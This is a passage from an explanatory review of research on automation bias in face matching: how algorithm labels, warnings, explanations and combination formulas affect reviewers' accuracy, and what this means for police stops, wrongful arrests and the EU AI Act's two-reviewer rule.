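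The delayed label influenced people more than the immediate one, if their first answers are a fair guide to what they would have said without help. Compared with those answers, a label shown beside the faces raised agreement with the system's wrong verdicts by about three points, and a label shown after people contradicted the system raised it by 12. People may be more likely to reconsider when told they disagree with the system than when they see a label in the corner of the screen. They were fairly good at deciding when to switch to the system's answer, but they got a second chance only when they disagreed with it.

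The break-even rule explains why accuracy did not fall. Agreement with wrong verdicts rose by nine points and agreement with correct verdicts by less than two, but correct verdicts were 12 times as common, so the smaller rise had the larger effect on accuracy. Kokje and colleagues summarize all three experiments as reducing over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. That describes labels on request reasonably well, but the final answers in the third experiment showed the opposite pattern.

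People also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 whenever a label contradicted them. They were most confident when they rejected a wrong label. When they correctly switched to the label's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake, so an employer could not use low confidence to tell bad changes of mind from good ones.

### Answering first

In experiments by Hua and colleagues and by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, participants answered before seeing the algorithm's label, but wrong labels still led them to change some of their answers. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the label and the faces together, so the studies cannot show whether answering first made the labels less harmful.

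The same limitation applies to the experiment comparing professionals with novices in Ng's (2024) University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*. Ng recruited 28 people through a face-matching professional association, most of them facial examiners, and 28 novices of similar age and gender. Both groups judged 40 pairs of faces, rated their confidence, saw a label and answered again. Half of the labels were wrong.

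| Group | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong | Average trust in right labels (0–100) | Average trust in wrong labels (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95% | 72% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 88% | 68% | 72 | 52 |

Harder faces do not explain the whole drop in accuracy on wrong labels, because people also switched to incorrect answers. According to the thesis, professionals did so on 8.8% of mismatch pairs and 14.8% of match pairs, and novices on 9.4% and 15.5%. Committing to an answer first therefore did not fully protect either group. Professionals were clearly more accurate than novices when labels were right, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably when labels were wrong.

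Both groups trusted the wrong labels less, although nobody had told them which labels were wrong. This suggests people suspected that many of these labels were wrong, but the labels still made their answers less accurate. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious may therefore help less than hoped.

### Warnings and training

Researchers have tried several warnings to reduce the bias. Students who were told to ignore the labels still followed them, and describing a system as less accurate than it was had little effect. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues announced each new system with a message, which made at most a few points' difference. The messages named the system as A, B or C without saying how good it was, so people had to work out for themselves whether it was worse than the previous one.

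Stronger results come from a task without faces. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people diagnosed an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in tissue samples. An AI helped with the first 60 samples, and its mistakes were all of the same kind. People then judged 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

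In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. A third group received no figure. Emphasising errors was better at reducing both people's tendency to follow wrong recommendations and the bias they carried into later decisions. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people acquired.

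The third experiment added a group that received the warning but worked without the AI. The warning gave some protection to people who had the AI's help, but they still made more errors than this group. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that earlier research had not clearly shown that telling users about errors protects their decisions. They cite studies by Kim and Song in which people accepted less advice once they knew a system's accuracy, but it made no difference whether the researchers stated it as a success rate or an error rate.

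It is doubtful how much of this applies to faces. People could do the tissue task well alone and could notice the AI's mistakes, so they lost little by doubting it. If a system is right 80% of the time, a warning that lowers users' accuracy by one percentage point when the advice is correct must raise it by four points when the advice is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same. The same warning could lower overall accuracy with a face recognition system that is right 92.5% of the time and more accurate than its users.

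A study that tests a warning in face matching would therefore have to report how many correct labels people reject because of the warning. It should also test whether people pick up an algorithm's tendencies. Mueller and colleagues found that people's first answers leaned toward "match", which hints that they might, although the system in that study made no errors for people to copy.

No face-matching study appears to have tested whether training reviewers to recognise an algorithm's typical mistakes reduces the bias. Ng recommends teaching users about the limits of face recognition but did not test this. Carragher and colleagues showed example labels to all their volunteers, so they had no comparison group for measuring whether the examples helped.

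A useful course would have to do more than tell reviewers that systems make mistakes, since that encourages them to doubt every label. It could show them pairs that the algorithm misjudged alongside similar pairs that it judged correctly, and teach them to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It is unclear whether people can learn this. When a system's errors involve close lookalikes, there may be little in the photographs to learn from.

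Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that deferring to a system interferes with a person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high. They suggest making deference harder with "reflection machines", which question users about their decisions, and with "defeaters", a philosophical term for considerations that undermine the reasons for a belief. A defeater for a "same" label might be a note that the two ears have different shapes. Neither proposal appears to have been tested on face matching. Both could also backfire with an accurate system, because reviewers who have to justify agreeing with a label, but not disagreeing, have a reason to overrule correct labels.

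### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation should in principle be more selective than a warning, because it could help people reject a poorly founded label and trust a good one. The simplest explanation is to show the number the label is based on, but this has so far brought small gains at best. Ng tested it with many more wrong labels than other researchers had.

The 36 participants judged two blocks of face pairs, one with labels alone and one with labels and a dissimilarity score. The score is higher when the algorithm rates two faces as less alike. In nearly all the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person, and the system wrongly labelled half of these pairs "different".

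| Display | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 85% | 57% |
| Label and dissimilarity score | 85% | 55% |

The scores made no reliable difference to accuracy or to how much people trusted each label. But they had little chance to help. Ng put the wrong "different" labels on the match pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the number beside a wrong label tended to support it. Ng also excluded the few mismatch pairs from the analysis, so the result does not cover false matches.

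An earlier pilot with 32 students suggested that scores from a poor algorithm can make people worse at face matching. Students who saw dissimilarity scores without labels were worse at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs than students who saw no scores. The algorithm ranked a random match pair as more alike than a random mismatch pair only 74% of the time. But the evidence is weak, because the published statistics suggest that the statistical test counted each student twice.

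Heat maps offer a different kind of explanation by colouring the parts of a face that contributed most to the algorithm's result. A reviewer might then notice, for example, that a "same" label depended mainly on similar hairlines. Ng proposed heat maps to help people decide when to trust a system but did not test them.

The closest experiment that Kokje and colleagues cite is by Boyd and colleagues (2022), who studied how people examine computer-generated faces. People did better when they saw the AI's decision, but heat maps did not help. That task is not one-to-one matching, and Kokje and colleagues say user studies of such explanations in face recognition have been lacking.

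Heat maps may reduce the bias less than hoped, because they show where the algorithm found its evidence but not whether that evidence is good. A wrong label comes with a heat map too, and a patch of colour around the eyes looks much the same whether the eyes belong to one person or to two people who resemble each other. A map may reveal an obvious fault, such as reliance on the background, but the map for a pair of lookalikes would probably seem sensible.

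Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect explanations to help. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review that combined many experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Results vary between individual studies. Kokje and colleagues describe a nutrition study in which explanations on request and other ways of delaying help, analysed together, reduced over-reliance. In another study, on classifying objects, people who asked for explanations rejected fewer correct recommendations but accepted just as many wrong ones. With an accurate face recognition system, getting people to reject fewer correct labels would be more valuable than reducing over-reliance, since those rejections cause most of the mistakes.

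### Independent judgment combined by formula

The remedies so far leave the reviewer to decide how much weight the algorithm deserves, and people judge this badly. An organisation could instead hide the algorithm's output from the reviewer, so that the label cannot sway them, then record the reviewer's own rating and use a formula to combine the two.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this with existing data from 73 people who had judged 84 pairs of faces. They included forensic examiners, students and untrained people with an interest in the field. Everyone had answered on a scale from 1 (sure the faces show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people). The researchers converted the algorithm's measure of difference, s, to the same scale:

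converted score = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s) × (5 − 1) + 1

Researchers converted the algorithm's value to the scale people used, then averaged it with the person's rating. If the algorithm's values run from 0 to 2, for example, a value of 0.5 becomes 2, or fairly sure that the faces match. If the reviewer answers 5, the average is 3.5, which leans toward "different people". When the two disagree, the more confident rating thus has more influence on which way the average leans.

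The table gives the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing) for this test and for a second one, in which 184 people judged 20 difficult pairs and the researchers used a different algorithm.

| Arrangement | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Average after combining everyone with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Average after combining only people close enough in accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |

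Combining a person's judgments with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. The combination could still be more accurate than the algorithm alone when the person scored up to 0.092 lower than the algorithm on the first test, or up to 0.188 lower on the second. Beyond those limits, the algorithm was usually more accurate alone.

Hiding the label is therefore not enough. When the researchers combined each person's judgments with the algorithm's on the first test, 18 of the 73 pairings did worse than the algorithm alone. On the second test, the pairings did worse than the algorithm on average. Ng also combined people's ratings with an algorithm's scores, and the result was more accurate than the people but less accurate than the algorithm.

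The selective version may be less safe in practice than its results suggest. Phillips and colleagues chose each limit because it gave the best results for the people in that test, then reported the results for the same people. The two limits also differ by a factor of two, so an employer could not simply adopt either figure. It would have to measure its own reviewers and algorithm on faces like those the reviewers see at work, then check the limit on a new set of faces.

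The published averages also don't show how many of the algorithm's wrong decisions the formula corrected, or how many correct ones it made wrong. The area under the curve measures how well the combined ratings rank the pairs, without setting a threshold for calling two faces the same person. An organisation worried mainly about false matches would need both counts at the threshold it intended to use.

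A second person can also take the algorithm's place. With the best possible choice of partners, pairs of people who had judged the faces separately did about as well as the selective combination with the algorithm on the first test, averaging 0.973, but reliably worse on the second, averaging 0.961. Random pairs did much worse, averaging 0.946 and 0.874, so this arrangement also depends on knowing how good each reviewer is.

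Adding a person helps less as algorithms improve. The algorithm in the first test dates from 2015. The newer network that Carragher and Hancock used made no mistakes on the longer version of the same test, and a reviewer's rating cannot improve a perfect ranking. A person could still improve accuracy on the poor photographs and close lookalikes that a modern system gets wrong, provided that the person's errors differ from the algorithm's.

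Using a formula also takes the final decision away from the reviewer. If the law or the employer requires a person to decide, someone must look at the combined result and be free to overrule it. That person would again be judging faces after seeing a verdict. No face-matching experiment appears to have tested whether a combined verdict sways people less than an algorithm's label does.

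## What the experiments can say about police and border work

Police and border reviewers differ from the volunteers in these experiments in who they are, what they see, how often their system errs, what happens when they make a mistake and whether they find out about it. Some of these differences should make wrong labels sway reviewers more, and others less. No field study appears to have compared officers' decisions on the same faces with and without a label. Field evidence can therefore show that officers accept false matches, but not how many they would have accepted without the label.

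### Who reviews and what they see

Some police forces leave face matching to specialists. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), allows only trained investigators to run searches and compare the results. In other forces, the reviewer may be a detective or street officer who does this only occasionally.

Professionals with heavier workloads seem to make fewer errors. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks down the error rates in Heyer and colleagues' 2018 study by workload. Professionals who did one to ten reviews a day erred 24% of the time, compared with 18% for those who did 11 to 50 and 10% for those who did more. Novices erred 19% of the time. Busy reviewers may have learned from practice, or employers may give most of the work to people who are good at it. Either way, labels should change fewer of their answers, provided they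 give the labels no more weight than volunteers do. They would still be susceptible, since the professionals in Ng's experiment also switched to wrong answers. There is little reason to expect labels to affect occasional reviewers less than they affected volunteers in the laboratory.

Most experiments showed one pair of faces with a verdict, whereas a police search usually produces a list of candidates. The NYPD's software generates a "pool of possible match candidates", and the department's description of the process mentions neither scores nor ranks. The FBI's system returns a ranked list, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*. The length of such a list depends on how many top matches the system is set to return and how similar a face must be to be included, according to Britain's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025).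 A list without a verdict should push reviewers toward "same" less than a green label does, but its order may still steer them, as it seems to have done with fingerprint examiners, so the net effect is hard to predict.

The detective may receive a much simpler result than the list. In a Florida case described below, the system returned several possible matches to a suspect, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). But according to the police report, as summarised in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the software identified the suspect as Robert Dillon with 93 percent confidence. Such numbers are usually similarity scores, and if this one was, someone had presented it as a probability.

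Police images are also often much worse than the photographs in the experiments. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people were right only 50.7% of the time when the eyes were ten pixels apart and 35.9% when they were five pixels apart, which is at or below chance. Their confidence was still 77% and 71%. People who can see so little have almost no evidence to weigh against a label, so poor images should increase the label's effect. The mask experiments suggest the same, which makes this one of the better-supported predictions.

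### How often the system is wrong

Reviewers have little reason to doubt a label when errors are rare, but how rare errors are depends on the job. Suppose an e-gate operates exactly at Frontex's limits, accepting 0.1% of impostors and refusing 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose also that 1,000 (an invented figure) of ten million travellers are impostors.

| Traveller | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
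|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 9,499,050 | 499,950 |
| Impostor | 1 | 999 |

The supervising officer would almost never meet a wrong "same" label, while 99.8% of the "different" labels would be wrong. The officer would learn from experience to overrule refusals, and the main danger would be letting through one of the 999 impostors whom the gate had correctly stopped. This error would be under-reliance on the label, the opposite of what most of this research was designed to measure. No face-matching experiment appears to have tested labels with error rates this unequal.

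Database searches routinely return wrong candidates. At most one person on a list can be the culprit, and if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Seeing wrong faces constantly could make reviewers more sceptical, but the Australian passport staff who worked with such lists still often chose wrong faces.

Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, can look almost perfect when errors are measured against every face scanned. The Eurasia Review opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites Western Australia Police figures for a 2026 trial that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The errors amount to 0.0009% of faces but 3.8% of alerts. The error rate among alerts is the one that matters to a reviewer, and it is close to the error rates of the better simulated systems.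 The police figures do not show how officers judged the alerts.

### Alerts on London streets

The most detailed observation of reviewers at work is older. For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six live deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. The system raised an alert when a passer-by's similarity score reached 0.55. Officers in a control room compared the two images and decided whether colleagues on the street should stop the person. The table uses the alerts the researchers counted as eligible for analysis.

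| Location | Alerts | Officers rejected | Officers lost the person | Stopped the right person | Stopped the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. The headline's "four out of five" counts all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors, although nobody checked the identity of 20 of those people. Officers checked 22 people, and 64% of them were the wrong person.

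Officers were supposed to accept an alert only if it was more likely right than wrong. Even if every alert they rejected was wrong, and the four people they lost track of were all really on the watchlist, they accepted 14 of 30 wrong alerts. This rate is high, but it does not measure automation bias, because other factors could also have led officers to accept wrong alerts. The images were sometimes blurred, the system had picked out lookalikes, and officers had only seconds to decide.

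Officers accepted the first seven eligible alerts, six of which were wrong, and then rejected 16 of the next 35. Fussey and Murray report that early briefings exaggerated the system's accuracy, with claims such as it being "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, and that this overconfidence faded. Officers may have followed the system less as they saw it fail. But the locations and watchlists also changed, so the observations cannot isolate the effect of trust.

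According to the published scores, all nine wrong stops in Soho and Romford followed alerts that scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while six of the eight right stops followed alerts that scored 0.61 or more. An officer who distrusted alerts near the threshold would have avoided most of the wrong stops but missed up to two wanted people. This pattern comes from only 17 stops and is easy to spot in hindsight, but it supports the idea that an alert's distance from the threshold is useful information.

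### What a mistake costs and who finds out

A volunteer's mistake in an experiment has no consequences for anyone, but a wrong stop in London could mean five plainclothes officers surrounding a 14-year-old schoolboy, as happened in Romford. Stopping 14 innocent people to find eight wanted ones is worthwhile only if missing a wanted person is at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping an innocent one (14 / 8). Officers seem to have accepted a trade-off of this kind, since during the last deployment they adopted a policy of intervening whenever people in the control room disagreed.

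High stakes could strengthen or weaken the labels' effect on reviewers, depending on which mistake they would be blamed for. Officers have a reason to accept "same" labels if they fear missing a suspect, but a reason to doubt them if they fear a lawsuit over a false match. None of the face-matching experiments varied these stakes, so there is almost no evidence on this point.

Feedback also differs. The London officers learned within minutes whether a stop was right, but never learned whether a rejection was right. When most stops are wrong, this feedback should make officers more sceptical. In a database search, the truth may take months to emerge and may never reach the reviewer, and a border officer who accepts an impostor will probably never know. A lack of feedback should let misplaced trust persist, but the evidence for this is weak because Fysh's experiments left the effect of feedback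 unclear.

### From a false match to an arrest

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police have wrongly arrested since 2019 after false matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The count doesn't show how often false matches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many false matches reviewers caught.

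In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition on video of a bank fraud, and the software pointed to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman. An investigator then checked the result by comparing the video images with her driving licence and social media photographs. Thubron reports in *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* that the investigator concluded she matched in facial features, body type and hairstyle. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been over 1,200 miles away.

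The investigator may have seen a likeness because the software had suggested one. But face recognition software finds lookalikes, and people sometimes mistake lookalikes for the same person without prompting, as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' tests did. Attributing the mistake to automation bias would require knowing how the investigator would have judged the same photographs without the software's match.

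Failing to look for an alibi is a separate fault, which police could commit just as easily after a neighbour's tip. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge appears to have relied only on the match and these basic comparisons. The two faults may still be connected, because an officer who is sure of a match sees less need to check for an alibi.

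Dillon's case comes closer to the definition of automation bias because it involved contrary evidence. Police searched for the suspect in 2023 and arrested Dillon in 2024, and he sued in 2026. According to the lawsuit, the search used phone photographs of a screen showing security footage. A restaurant manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and licence plate readers had not recorded his vehicles nearby. Police never asked for the records of the suspect's mobile order. The complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the officer treated the result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If a court finds this true, the officer favoured the system's output over contrary evidence. However, investigators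 can discount contrary evidence about any suspect they have settled on, whether or not a computer supplied the name.

### Treating a match as a lead

Police rules commonly allow a match to start an investigation but not to justify an arrest by itself. The NYPD requires other evidence before an arrest and attaches a notice of this rule to every "possible match report". The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends the same limit.

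The experiments support the reason for this rule. The volunteers tested by Carragher and Hancock often missed a system's errors, so a match that an officer has checked and accepted is weaker evidence than two independent identifications.

A written rule may still do little to change how police use face recognition matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a case from Florence, Kentucky, where, according to the complaint, matches already counted only as leads under department policy. The plaintiff accuses a detective of relying solely on a match. In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

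The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) tries to prevent this with wording and rules about evidence. Its members are police and intelligence bodies and companies, including face recognition developers, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. Fitzgerald quotes a draft, open for comment until May 2026, that would require every result to carry a disclaimer that it "is not a positive identification". Warnings have done little to stop volunteers following labels, so the disclaimer alone may not help much.

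The draft also tells police not to rely on an eyewitness alone to corroborate a match, and Detroit's 2023 directive bars arrests based on that combination. Jalil Richardson's case illustrates the risk. In 2025, software used by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office flagged him as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. The only further step Reason magazine could identify was a photo lineup. He spent 86 days in custody, although time cards showed he had been at work in another state. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

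A lineup is poor confirmation of a face recognition match because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 10% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 60%. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom the witness picks 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%. This argument comes from probability and eyewitness research, and the experiments on labels neither support nor undermine it.

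### Requiring a second person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule covers remote biometric identification, such as live cameras and database searches, but not one-to-one checks at an e-gate. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match does the most harm. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

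How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each accepts 30% of wrong "same" labels and 90% of correct ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Who must accept the match | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Both reviewers | 9% | 81% |
| Either reviewer | 51% | 99% |

London's last deployment was close to the case in the bottom row of the table. Street officers received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, which the police intended as a further check. Fussey and Murray found that these officers never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but often overruled decisions not to. The officers' own decisions led to at least five stops, and in three of those they stopped the wrong person.

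Article 14 requires two reviewers, as in the middle row of the table, but the real gain would be smaller than the table shows because a lookalike that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the other. If each reviewer accepted 50% of the harder half of the wrong labels and 10% of the easier half, they would jointly accept 13%, not the 9% expected if their errors were independent. If both saw the label, any bias from it would also affect both. The AI Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two reviewers to be the person operating the system.

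The tests by Phillips and colleagues only partly support the rule, because random pairs of people did much worse than carefully chosen pairs. No face-matching experiment appears to have tested two reviewers who both see a label.

Procedures vary in how independent the second reviewer is from the first. At the NYPD, colleagues review a candidate whom the first investigator has already picked. Fitzgerald advises lawyers to ask whether the reviewers knew each other's decisions. Under a World Economic Forum framework quoted by the vendor IDEMIA (2025), a second expert repeats the search from the beginning. This could protect the second expert from the first person's opinion, but the same software would presumably return the same faces in the same order.

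### Making reviewers aware of the bias

Article 14 also addresses automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override a system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The awareness requirement has the weakest experimental support, because warnings have helped little in face matching. Awareness could also lead reviewers to reject more correct labels.

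DHS, DOJ and OSTP favour changing what the screen shows as well as training the user. They suggest unranked lists, or ranked lists with scores and a caution that the top candidate is not necessarily the best. They leave agencies to decide whether scores should appear by default, which is reasonable because experiments on scores have had mixed results. They also recommend a warning when a search returns only one candidate, because the operator might take that person for a true match. Single candidates seem risky because the reviewer has no other face to compare with the suspect's, but no face-matching experiment appears to have tested whether such a warning works.
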